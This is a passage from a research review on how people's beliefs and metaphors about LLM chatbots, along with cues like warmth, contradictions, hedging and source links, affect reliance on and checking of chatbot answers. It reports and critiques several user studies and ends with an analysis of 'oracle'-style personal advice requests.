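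Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who saw none), even though the videos described LLMs quite differently.

Trust in the models' output, by contrast, was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. So the video that made LLMs seem most human produced the least trust, which contradicts the simple view that people trust a machine more the more human it seems. But only the difference between the tool and companion groups was reliable, so the tool video may have raised trust, the companion video may have lowered it, or both. The tool video also told people what LLMs do well, which is a reason to trust their output regardless of the metaphor.

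### Eight questions for Theta

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants, who used LLMs no more than once or twice a week. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs as before. This time the participants also answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious LLM. One question asked whether food usually takes 7 or 30 seconds to get from the mouth to the stomach (the researchers counted 7 as correct).

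The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each answer had a verdict and a short explanation, without sources. Every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and two of each contradicted themselves. For example, one right answer confirmed that people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica. It then said that the government had completely banned diving there, and later that licensed companies offered diving trips.

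Chen and colleagues counted a participant as relying on Theta whenever the participant's answer matched Theta's.

| | Answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| After no video | 76% |
| After the machine video | 75% |
| After the tool video | 74% |
| After the companion video | 77% |
| When Theta was consistent | 85% |
| When Theta contradicted itself | 62% |
| When Theta was right | 71% |
| When Theta was wrong | 80% |

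The four groups differed by about two percentage points, which is well within chance (p = .49). The participants were light users, the people a description might be expected to influence most.

The machine video did change how people reacted to contradictions. People who watched it agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62% across all participants, which implies about 64% in the other three groups. They agreed with slightly more of the consistent answers (87% compared with about 84%). The effect of inconsistency differed significantly between the groups (p = .012). Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting LLMs as machines may make people more sceptical of unreliable answers.

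These results do not fit well with the idea that people rely on a chatbot because of the kind of mind they think it has. The companion video changed beliefs about the chatbot's mind without changing reliance. The machine video made people less willing to accept some answers, but in the first experiment it had no detectable effect on ratings of mental capacities. Its viewers had just heard how a model produces text, which may have prompted them to read more critically.

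### Why more caution was not better judgement

Rejecting answers that contradicted themselves couldn't be expected to help in this experiment, because the researchers had made inconsistent answers right exactly as often as consistent ones. Suppose a viewer of the machine video sees 100 inconsistent answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and accepts 57 of them instead of 64. If the seven extra rejections fall evenly on right and wrong answers, she avoids three or four mistakes and makes three or four new ones.

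The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix fit this. Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly whether Theta was consistent or not. The appendix does not break accuracy down by video, and the main analysis did not separately test whether the videos changed people's response to right answers and to wrong ones, because the researchers didn't expect participants to know which were which. The published results therefore don't show whether any group judged the answers better. The researchers recorded every participant's answer to every question, so they have the data to find out.

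A score of 45% is below the 50% that participants would get by tossing a coin or always agreeing with Theta. Overreliance was about 80% and underreliance about 29%, so *d'*, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about −0.3. When Theta was wrong, participants were more confident in their own answers (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.82 when it was right) and spent eight seconds less on the question.

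The choice of questions probably explains this. They came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they tested 32 on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On questions like these, many people start with the wrong answer in mind. Someone who already believes that food takes 30 seconds to reach the stomach will agree with Theta when it makes the same mistake, and would have given that answer without help. Some of the 80% is therefore agreement by coincidence, and the experiment can't show how much, because participants didn't answer before they saw Theta's reply.

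Contradictions are a better sign of error outside the experiment than in it. When Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT defend both the right and the wrong answer to each of the 12 questions, three of the wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the right ones did. Judging by the agreement rates above, if Theta's answers had contained contradictions in those proportions, viewers of the machine video would have got about one more question in 100 right than the other groups. The gain would be small because most wrong answers are consistent. For example, the chatbot's reply about the landlord's fourteen days contained no contradiction for Ruth or Daniel to notice.

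### Intelligence and experience

A cleaner way to measure reliance is to let people answer first and then see whether advice changes their minds. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) did this with 410 Americans in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labeled as ChatGPT's and could switch. These choices came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the accuracy of the advice.

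Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states, either before or after the population questions. Ten related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The advice conflicted with the participant's first answer on 39% of the questions, and participants switched on 58% of those. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often, while those who credited it with more experience switched less often. The fitted equation, where *I* and *E* are a participant's average ratings for intelligence and experience, is

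switches per 100 disagreements = constant + 0.31 × *I* − 1.04 × *E* + 0.01 × *I* × *E*

For somebody who attributes almost no experience to ChatGPT, an intelligence rating 25 points higher (one standard deviation) goes with about 8 more switches per 100 disagreements. The effect of experience depends on the intelligence rating. At the average intelligence rating of 59, each additional point of experience goes with about 0.45 fewer switches (−1.04 + 0.59 = −0.45), so an experience rating 19 points higher (one standard deviation) goes with 8 or 9 fewer. This second figure is rough because the evidence for the last term in the equation is weak and its coefficient is rounded.

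Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see emotional machines as volatile or biased, and therefore as poor sources of facts. But the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random. People who often used social AI such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice, and they may differ from other users in many other ways.

Participants separately rated how likely they thought ChatGPT was to be conscious. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to take it (−0.10). The data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings had no relationship with taking advice than if they had a positive one. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people rely on it more.

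The experiment can't show whose reliance was appropriate. The advice was right 62% of the time and the participants' first answers 63%, so when the two conflicted, each was right about half the time. Switching to the advice therefore had little effect on average accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it.

Chen and colleagues found part of the same pattern in an exploratory analysis of the answers to Theta's questions. People who rated LLMs higher on cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, while ratings for emotional capacities had no detectable relationship with agreement. Starting from 75% agreement, a rating one point higher on the seven-point cognitive scale is associated with about 78% agreement.

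These results suggest one reason the companion video didn't change reliance. It raised the cognitive and emotional ratings equally, and in the population experiment the corresponding beliefs had opposite relationships with taking advice, so based on the coefficients above, the two changes would roughly cancel out. However, emotional ratings didn't predict reliance on Theta, so there may have been no opposing effects to cancel out.

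The distinction may also explain why making a chatbot act more human doesn't reliably make people trust it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone and a varying response speed, and it showed warmth and asked social questions. Users rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more intelligent or competent. It also didn't generally raise trust, either in a questionnaire or in a game played for real money, and the effects on trust differed between countries.

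### Cues in the answer

The videos may have had so little effect because the answers gave people more information to judge by. A contradiction reduced agreement by 23 points, about ten times the largest difference between the video groups. Kim and colleagues had found other strong cues when they gave 308 people Theta's answers with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column is calculated from their averages.

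| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources improved calibration by raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Some participants said they had overruled Theta because a linked page contradicted it. A video can't help in this way because it is the same whichever answer follows.

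But strong cues don't necessarily cancel a weak one. Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random, so if the companion video made people slightly more willing to agree, that effect should have appeared in addition to the effect of contradictions. Cues explain the missing effect only if people set aside their general beliefs whenever an answer gives them something else to judge.

The population experiment allows a rough test of whether beliefs matter more when there are fewer cues, because its advice was only a country's name. One step on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 16 points on the scale that Colombatto and colleagues used, and a difference of that size went with about 5 more switches per 100 disagreements. Since people disagreed with the advice on only 39% of the questions, that is about 2 more agreements per 100 questions, compared with about 3 for Theta's detailed answers.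 The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but beliefs don't seem to have mattered more in the population experiment.

### What people learn from use

Another possibility is that using a chatbot quickly corrects whatever the video suggested. Chen and colleagues asked some participants about mental capacities before Theta's questions and others afterwards. Among those who had seen the companion video, cognitive ratings averaged 5.83 before the questions and 5.41 after them. In the tool group, they averaged 5.33 before and 4.79 after. Both differences were statistically significant, but the study detected no change across the three videos together, or in emotional ratings.

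This correction is too small to explain the result. After eight questions, the companion group still gave cognitive ratings about 0.6 points higher than the tool group did, so their beliefs hadn't converged. If use had gradually removed an effect on reliance, the groups should have differed on the first question or two. Comparing early and late questions could test that.

Colombatto and colleagues found no sign that people corrected their beliefs about ChatGPT. Those who rated its intelligence after 40 rounds of advice gave it about the same score (60) as those who rated it before (58), even though more than a third of the advice was wrong. People who received more accurate advice didn't rate ChatGPT as more intelligent or take more of its advice. One difference between the experiments is that Theta visibly contradicted itself, while nobody told the participants in the population experiment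 which advice was wrong, and people probably can't learn from mistakes they don't notice.

Using a chatbot can also create lasting beliefs. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who had an AI companion tended to see a new, generic chatbot much as they saw their own companion, even though the new one was not designed for companionship. A five-minute video may have little influence on someone with months of such experience.

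### The size of the dose

A simple calculation supports the idea that the videos were too weak. Suppose the relationship between cognitive ratings and agreement is entirely causal, so that raising someone's rating by one point raises their agreement with Theta from 75% to 78%. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point, so it would have raised agreement by about 1.5 percentage points, to 76.5%.

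The companion group was 0.75 points above the group that saw no video. But the margin of error was about five points in either direction, so the experiment couldn't have distinguished an increase of 1.5 points from no increase. The result is consistent with beliefs affecting reliance slightly or not at all, but it is evidence against the idea that calling a chatbot a companion makes people much more likely to accept its answers to factual questions.

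A stronger message might not change much either. On the same assumption, raising agreement from 75% to 85% would take an increase of nearly four points in the cognitive rating, but ratings were already around 5 out of 7, which left room for only about two. Years of advertising and films might influence people in ways that a single video can't, and Chen and colleagues call for longer studies. But to change agreement much on questions of this kind, repeated exposure would have to work in some way other than raising the same ratings slightly.

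### The kind of task

The relationship between beliefs and reliance may be stronger for other tasks. Whether a chatbot has feelings matters little when someone asks how long food takes to reach the stomach, but it might well matter when they ask about a divorce. This explains why emotional beliefs had no effect on reliance. The explanation is less convincing for cognitive beliefs, because the companion video also raised people's ratings of LLMs on capacities such as knowing and reasoning, which are relevant to any factual question.

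Colombatto and colleagues expect emotional attributions to matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 115 people talked to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. These traits had stronger effects when the topic was subjective, such as relationship advice, and people felt more connected to the chatbot on subjective topics than on objective ones. These findings are based on ratings, though, and don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

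Behaviour did change in an experiment on personal writing. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences. Some participants first saw a bar chart of how much the AI supposedly valued things such as family, religion and work. The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI.

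This share averaged 24% in the group that saw only the chart before writing and 36% in the group that saw no chart. Two other groups saw the chart after answering questions about their own values, and one of them saw their answers displayed beside the AI's. Reliance was also lower in these two groups than in the group that saw no chart, but not significantly. The main p-value (below .01) overstates the strength of the evidence because the test treated each person's two texts as independent observations. Someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably do the same in the next.

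If the effect is real, the description probably worked by giving people a reason to act that fitted the task. A writer who learns that the AI has values of its own may not want it to describe her family's Diwali, even if its suggestions don't reveal those values. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral. The chart seems to have made little difference when people had nothing personal to express. When asked to request two weeks' leave from a boss, people in every group wrote mostly vague messages.

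Personal writing has no wrong answers, so using fewer suggestions is not a sign of better calibration.

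## Search engine expectations and the decision to check

The companion video shaped how people pictured the chatbot's mind but hardly changed how often they accepted its answers. The search engine metaphor, one of the most common in the metaphor survey, draws on people's habit of opening pages from search results. If any everyday metaphor improves calibration by changing what people do, it is most likely this one.

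### From a list of links to one answer

People who think of a chatbot as a search engine expect that the answer already exists somewhere and has a source they can inspect. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) point out that a page of results also lets people see who published the sources and whether they agree. If Ruth searched for her deadline, she might find results from the housing authority, a law firm and a forum on the same page, and notice that one of them gave thirty days.

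A chatbot condenses such pages into one answer, which can hide the disagreement between them. People using a list of links read a source to get the answer, but chatbot users already have the answer, so reading the source is an extra task that most of the time only confirms what they have just read. This is a difference of degree, since search engines have long shown some short answers above the links.

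The difference between chatbots and search engines is also getting smaller. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and most search engines put an AI summary above their results. This was a problem for Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) in *The Decision to Verify*, when they wanted to give participants an ordinary search engine. They first chose a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but people in the pilot study abandoned it for Google. The researchers then linked to a Google tab that lists only web results, and counted any AI summary that people opened afterwards as an AI source. Comparing a chatbot to a search engine may therefore mean different things to different people. Someone who mostly reads the summary at the top of the page may not expect to open any of the results.

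### Choosing a delivery van

Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose the better SUV from each of five pairs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied in sentences. The last pair was the same for everyone and included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down.

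| | Search engine | LLM-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Overall experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The tool halved the time people needed and did not reduce their accuracy except when it made a mistake. In the last choice, 27 of the 51 people with the LLM-based tool got a wrong answer from it, and everyone in this small group chose the wrong car without asking again. Yet people with the tool rated the reliability of their results almost the same as the other group did.

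The wording of the queries mattered as well. Most of the people misled by their only query had pasted the whole question into the box. All eleven people who sent four or more queries got accurate answers and chose the right car. Looking up two measurements for two cars one at a time, as people do with a search engine, takes four queries. That habit may have protected them by accident, because the model didn't have to make the comparison it tended to get wrong. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to work this way, and careful people may send more queries.

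The experiment ran in the spring of 2023, and the tool neither searched the web nor cited anything. A current chatbot would make this particular mistake less often. The result is still evidence of how people respond to a wrong answer that reads well, because their response doesn't depend on how often they get one.

Comparisons that allowed more freedom have found smaller differences. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from NIM, a market research institute in Nuremberg, describes a study that randomly assigned 1,503 Americans to use ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks. They could also visit other websites. In their review of such comparisons, Yazan and colleagues report that the chatbot users visited fewer websites and made choices that were no worse. They also summarise an experiment in which people did 24 tasks with Microsoft's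 chatbot and its search engine. People performed equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot. In a third experiment, people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some explained that its answers "sounded reasonable".

Yazan and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment that shows how checking less can reduce accuracy. Participants in that experiment answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Some also saw answers from an "AI system A", which got four of the eight right. People who saw these answers reported searching the web for 19% of the questions, while those without AI reported searching for 93%. The group with AI got 64% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the group without it.

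The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so it was bound to do some harm. When it was right, people who saw its answers were more accurate than those who didn't (89% compared with 78%), but when it was wrong they were much less accurate (33% compared with 65%). On these figures, seeing the AI's answers would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about three quarters of the time. Many current models would exceed that on everyday questions, so the same behaviour that lowered accuracy in the experiment could raise it in ordinary use.

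### Links that few people open

When a chatbot cites its sources, users can follow the links as they would with a search engine, but most don't. In the medical experiment, where the AI's answers came with links, people clicked on at least one link for 31% to 35% of the answers. Yet they said they had drawn on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some seem to have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant said they took an answer to be right if a link's title agreed with it.

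*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a similar figure from its experiments with Theta, the fictitious LLM. People opened a source for 28% of answers with only a verdict and links, and for 22% to 25% of answers that also had an explanation. The explanation may have made clicking seem unnecessary.

Links nevertheless made people less likely to accept wrong answers, as the last section described. They also increased the average time people spent on a question, by about 11 seconds when Theta's verdict was right and by 30 seconds when it was wrong, presumably because some people found that the linked page contradicted the wrong verdict and had to decide which to believe. So a minority who clicked may have produced much of the improvement.

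The links also affected trust whether or not people opened them. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible and that a lack of sources was a warning sign. When the verdict was wrong, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although only 32% of those answers were right. The search engine metaphor could strengthen this effect, since it already suggests that a page supports the answer.

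### People who always check and people who never do

Both of these experiments gave people links but recorded little about where else they went. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log every page participants visited during the task. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question appeared next to an answer, with links to its sources, from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or go anywhere else on the web.

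The chatbot answered a random three of the six questions correctly. Participants were randomly assigned either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm version gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

The researchers had planned to use a public collection of questions that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. So the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves, looking for topics on which websites contradict each other. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress of Nepal and northern India, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

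According to the logs, most participants opened at least one non-AI web page either for every one of the six questions (82 people) or for none of them (63). The other 54 did so for some questions. A visit could be brief, since a Google results page counted. Only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from the chatbot's links, so those who checked almost always ran their own search.

Yazan and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions, which model the logarithm of the odds that something happens. For opening an ordinary web page, the main terms are

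ln(odds of opening a page) = the person's own tendency − 2.72 × trust + 0.41 × perceived difficulty − 0.59 × warm chatbot + 0.02 × right answer

Trust in chatbots and perceived difficulty (how hard the participant thought the question was for the chatbot) are in standard deviations, and the last two variables are either 0 or 1. The last variable matters most for calibration, and it shows that people were no more likely to look something up when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = .92). The particular question made no measurable difference either. About 90% of the variation the model leaves unexplained is between people, so whether somebody checked depended mostly on who they were.

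The coefficient for trust is large, but it compares people who share the same underlying tendency. Averaged over everyone, it implies that a person with average trust opened an ordinary page for about 57% of the questions, while a person one standard deviation more trusting did so for about 37%.

The table shows what predicted agreement with the chatbot. An asterisk marks p-values below .05.

| | Assigned at random? | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
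|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | Yes | 0.66 | 0.72* |
| Trust in chatbots | No | 0.54* | 0.71* |
| Question seemed hard for the chatbot | No | −1.55* | −1.87* |
| AI pages opened | No | 0.53* | −0.16 |
| Ordinary pages opened | No | −0.14 | 0.11 |

Yazan and colleagues randomized only the chatbot's warmth and the correctness of its answers, so only the effects of these two can be read as causal. They call trust a prior attitude but measured it after the task. Low trust could have led participants to check answers, but checking could also have lowered their trust. A participant who looked up all six answers would have had several chances to see the chatbot contradicted, and might well have trusted chatbots less by the end. The same problem affects perceived difficulty, which participants rated after answering each question.

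Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, an increase of around ten percentage points for the average participant. The effect was significant only for wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the coefficient for right answers was nearly the same and just missed significance (p = .057). The data therefore give no reason to think that warmth acts on mistakes in particular. In signal detection terms, it seems to have lowered people's threshold for accepting any answer without affecting how well they told right answers from wrong ones. It didn't detectably change checking or overall accuracy.

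Even this result needs some caution, because the model adjusts for trust, confidence and perceived difficulty. Participants reported all three after seeing the chatbot, so its warmth could have influenced their answers. Adjusting for variables affected by the treatment can distort a randomised comparison. An unadjusted comparison of the two groups would be more convincing than a p-value of .03 from this model.

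### Asking another AI

People who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI summaries, got more questions right (coefficient 0.20, p = .008), but opening more ordinary pages made no difference (−0.03, p = .66). Yazan and colleagues conclude that verifying an answer with another AI could be useful.

Their own follow-up analysis weakens that advice. People who opened more AI pages on average were more accurate (coefficient 0.29, p < .001), but opening more than usual for a particular question did not predict accuracy (0.00). If consulting another AI corrected people's answers, they should have done better on the questions for which they consulted it more. It seems more likely that people inclined to use several AI tools are also better at this kind of question. However, most participants rarely opened an AI page, so the 0.00 estimate rests on little data.

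The choice of questions also put ordinary search at a disadvantage. The researchers picked topics on which sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asks which South American country is second to Brazil in plant diversity. The right answer is Colombia, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranks Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who checked the mosquito or Venezuela could easily find a page with the same wrong answer. A search would probably help much more with Ruth's deadline, because an official page settles the matter.

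Yazan and colleagues describe people who looked up every answer, and who preferred search results to the chatbot, as underrelying on it. That stretches the term, because a person who checks a right answer and then accepts it has lost some time but hasn't rejected the answer. How much the lost time matters depends on the chatbot's error rate. Someone who checks every answer will find a mistake about every second time if the chatbot is wrong half the time, but will usually have to check dozens of answers to find one if it is wrong on one answer in 50.

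### What people say they check

Survey answers suggest more selective checking than the logs do. After the task, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The researchers counted 115 who described checking under certain conditions, 33 who said they always checked, and 51 who didn't mention checking. In the logs, only 54 people opened ordinary pages for some questions and not others, while 82 did so for every question. Participants may have described judging each answer when they were mostly following a routine.

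Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people about their everyday use of chatbots. Most were students, and three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. Asked what role the chatbot played for them, most of the 132 who gave a usable answer described a tool, an assistant or a way to save time. Between 15% and 20% used words such as "mentor", "teammate" or "friend". Some combined a flattering role with a warning. One person, for example, described a teammate without judgement but still double-checked its work.

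Two thirds agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. Pyae also asked which kinds of output they always verify:

| Kind of output | Always verify it |
|---|---|
| Factual content | 68% |
| Numbers | 52% |
| Work-related output | 48% |
| Creative ideas | 37% |

Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. These answers describe a sensible policy, since a wrong fact usually does more harm than a weak idea for a story. But they are hard to reconcile with experiments in which people opened the cited sources for about a quarter to a third of the answers. Part of the gap may exist because people can also verify an answer by searching elsewhere or asking the chatbot again. People probably also overstate how much they check in order to look careful. In the medical experiment, they reported reading the links about twice as often as they clicked them, which suggests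 that overstatement could account for a large part of the gap.

Pyae's main finding is that trust and checking were unrelated (a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17). He argues that frequent users check out of habit, even when they trust the chatbot. The logs support the idea of habit, since people were consistent from one question to the next, but they don't support his claim about trust, because the more trusting participants opened fewer pages. The two studies may differ because Pyae used a single survey question for trust and another for checking, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. Yazan and colleagues may also have overestimated the relationship, if checking lowered trust during the task. A study that measured trust beforehand and logged the checking would help decide between these explanations.

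When Pyae asked people what would make them confident without double-checking, they most often asked for sources. People seldom open sources, so this confidence would come largely from seeing that they are there.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Unlike a label such as "search engine", which is the same for every answer, a cue in the answer can vary with the risk of error. The medical experiment was mainly designed to test one such cue. For one group, the AI began half of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For another, it used an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. The last column is calculated from those shares.

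| | Matched when it was right | Matched when it was wrong | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (matches by coincidence) | 78% | 35% | 1.1 |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 67% | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, confident answers | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 1.3 |
| "It's not clear" group, confident answers | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |

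Within each group, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI hedged, by 8 points in one group and 15 in the other, but they also accepted fewer right ones. Discrimination stayed the same in the "I'm not sure" group and fell in the other. One would expect this, because the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges, like Theta's contradictions, did not indicate errors.

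People whose AI sometimes said "I'm not sure" got 73% of the questions right overall, compared with 64% for people whose AI never hedged. They were also less likely to accept wrong answers, even when the AI sounded confident. Hearing it admit doubt may have reminded them that it could be wrong. They were still no more accurate than people who had no AI.

Spatharioti and colleagues tested a cue that did track errors. In a second experiment, with 120 people choosing cars, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. For the pair of cars that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of choices were right without colours, compared with 53% with red alone and 58% when the tool also coloured more probable numbers green. The colours made people more selective about when to follow up. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 out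 of 24 followed up when the first answer was sound and 15 out of 31 when it was doubtful. Without colours, only 2 out of 19 followed up. Ratings of the tool's reliability didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire would have missed most of the effect.

The design made checking unusually rewarding because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query after the first, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake.

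Contradictions and links can track errors outside such experiments too, and with Theta both had a larger effect than the videos. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies and find a similar contrast. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A metaphor resembles a general warning unless it prompts people to look at something that differs between answers, such as a source.

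### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have described a chatbot as a search engine to some users, given others a different description or none, and measured how often each group checked its answers. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list varied such a label. Spatharioti and colleagues came closest, calling one product "an experimental search engine" and the other "an experimental AI-generated search tool". But the products themselves differed, so the effect of the name cannot be separated from the effect of what people saw on the screen.

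Describing a chatbot as a search engine might lead people to open its sources, or it might make them confident enough that a source exists that they don't check. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same chatbot and the same mix of right and wrong answers, varying only the sentence in the introduction that makes the comparison, and recording which pages people open.

An experiment to detect a change in how often people check would have to be fairly large, because people differ so much in how often they do. If the 54 participants between the extremes in Yazan and colleagues' study looked up half of the questions on average, it would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change in the share of questions people look up. Detecting a five-point change would take more than 1,100 in each group.

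## Friend and oracle: warmth, advice and personal decisions

People ask chatbots for facts they could look up on an official page, such as the deadline for returning a deposit, but also for advice on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job. For advice, a user might prefer a friend or an oracle to a search engine. It is hard to say whether anyone trusts the chatbot's advice too much, because there is no official answer to check it against.

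### When no answer can be checked

Measuring overreliance requires knowing which answers are wrong. If a chatbot advises Ruth to resign and she regrets it, she still won't know how staying would have turned out. The right choice also depends on how much she values security or free time, and her priorities may change after she leaves. Some parts of the question have checkable answers, such as how much notice she must give, and her trust in those can be calibrated as it would be for any other fact. There is no agreed standard for how much she should trust the rest of the advice.

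In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) therefore use a different measure, which is whether the wording of a user's request hands a judgement to the chatbot or asks for help in reaching one. They distinguish four tasks, each with an "oracle" role for the chatbot and an alternative. The examples in the table are invented, and all come from somebody thinking of leaving a job.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative |
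|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this email mean my boss wants me gone?" | Contextualizer: "What are some ways to read this email?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Was she unfair to criticise me?" | Deliberator: "What would make her criticism fair or unfair?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I resign?" | Strategist: "What are my options besides resigning?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Make my letter shorter." |

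"Oracle" is the researchers' name for a pattern of use. Nobody told the users that the chatbot was an oracle, so the study doesn't test how that metaphor affects people. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the name fits imperfectly, because ancient oracles gave ambiguous replies that the asker had to interpret. Even a coin toss can help someone decide, because disappointment at the result shows them what they wanted. A chatbot's specific, confident answer leaves users less to work out for themselves.

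A language model sorted the requests, and it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But the wording of a request is imperfect evidence of what the user does with the reply. "Should I resign?" is a natural way to ask, and Ruth may treat the answer as one opinion among several. The categories also don't account for the stakes, so asking for a plan for the evening and asking whether to resign both count as oracle use. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured questions and not their effects, and they don't say which judgements people ought to keep for themselves.

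### Are people asking for more judgements?

The researchers applied their typology to prompts from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, and the researchers kept 60,376 of its prompts after filtering for personal content. ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people, collected in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles. Among those that did, over 90% of requests about understanding or judging were oracle requests, compared with between 44% and 56% of requests about choosing and writing.

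In WildChat, the interpreter and evaluator roles grew as a share of personal requests (a correlation with time of 0.55 for each), while the strategist role shrank (−0.72). Cheng and colleagues describe an increase between 2023 and 2026, but the public data can't establish one over that whole period because WildChat stops in May 2024 and ThoughtTrace is a single snapshot of different people. When the researchers measured each role as a share of all prompts, not just personal ones, the rise in the interpreter role was the only significant trend.

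Better evidence about the later years comes from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories. They uploaded 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026, to a tool that labelled each message and let them share only the labels. Oracle requests made up a steadily growing share of their personal requests (a correlation of 0.80). They also rose from 7.3% of all messages in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest three, but that trend was not significant (p = .11).

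The earliest period contains only 82 messages from three donors, while the latest contains 23,714 from all 52, so some of the increase may reflect who was using a chatbot at the time. The chatbots also changed. In the last two years of data, the odds that a message about work or learning asked for a decision grew by about 35% a year, but messages about relationships showed no such growth. Requests for ghost-writing declined in both areas.

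Before uploading their data, the donors ranked the roles by how often they used them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, but it came first in the logs. They ranked "deliberator" second, but it came second to last.

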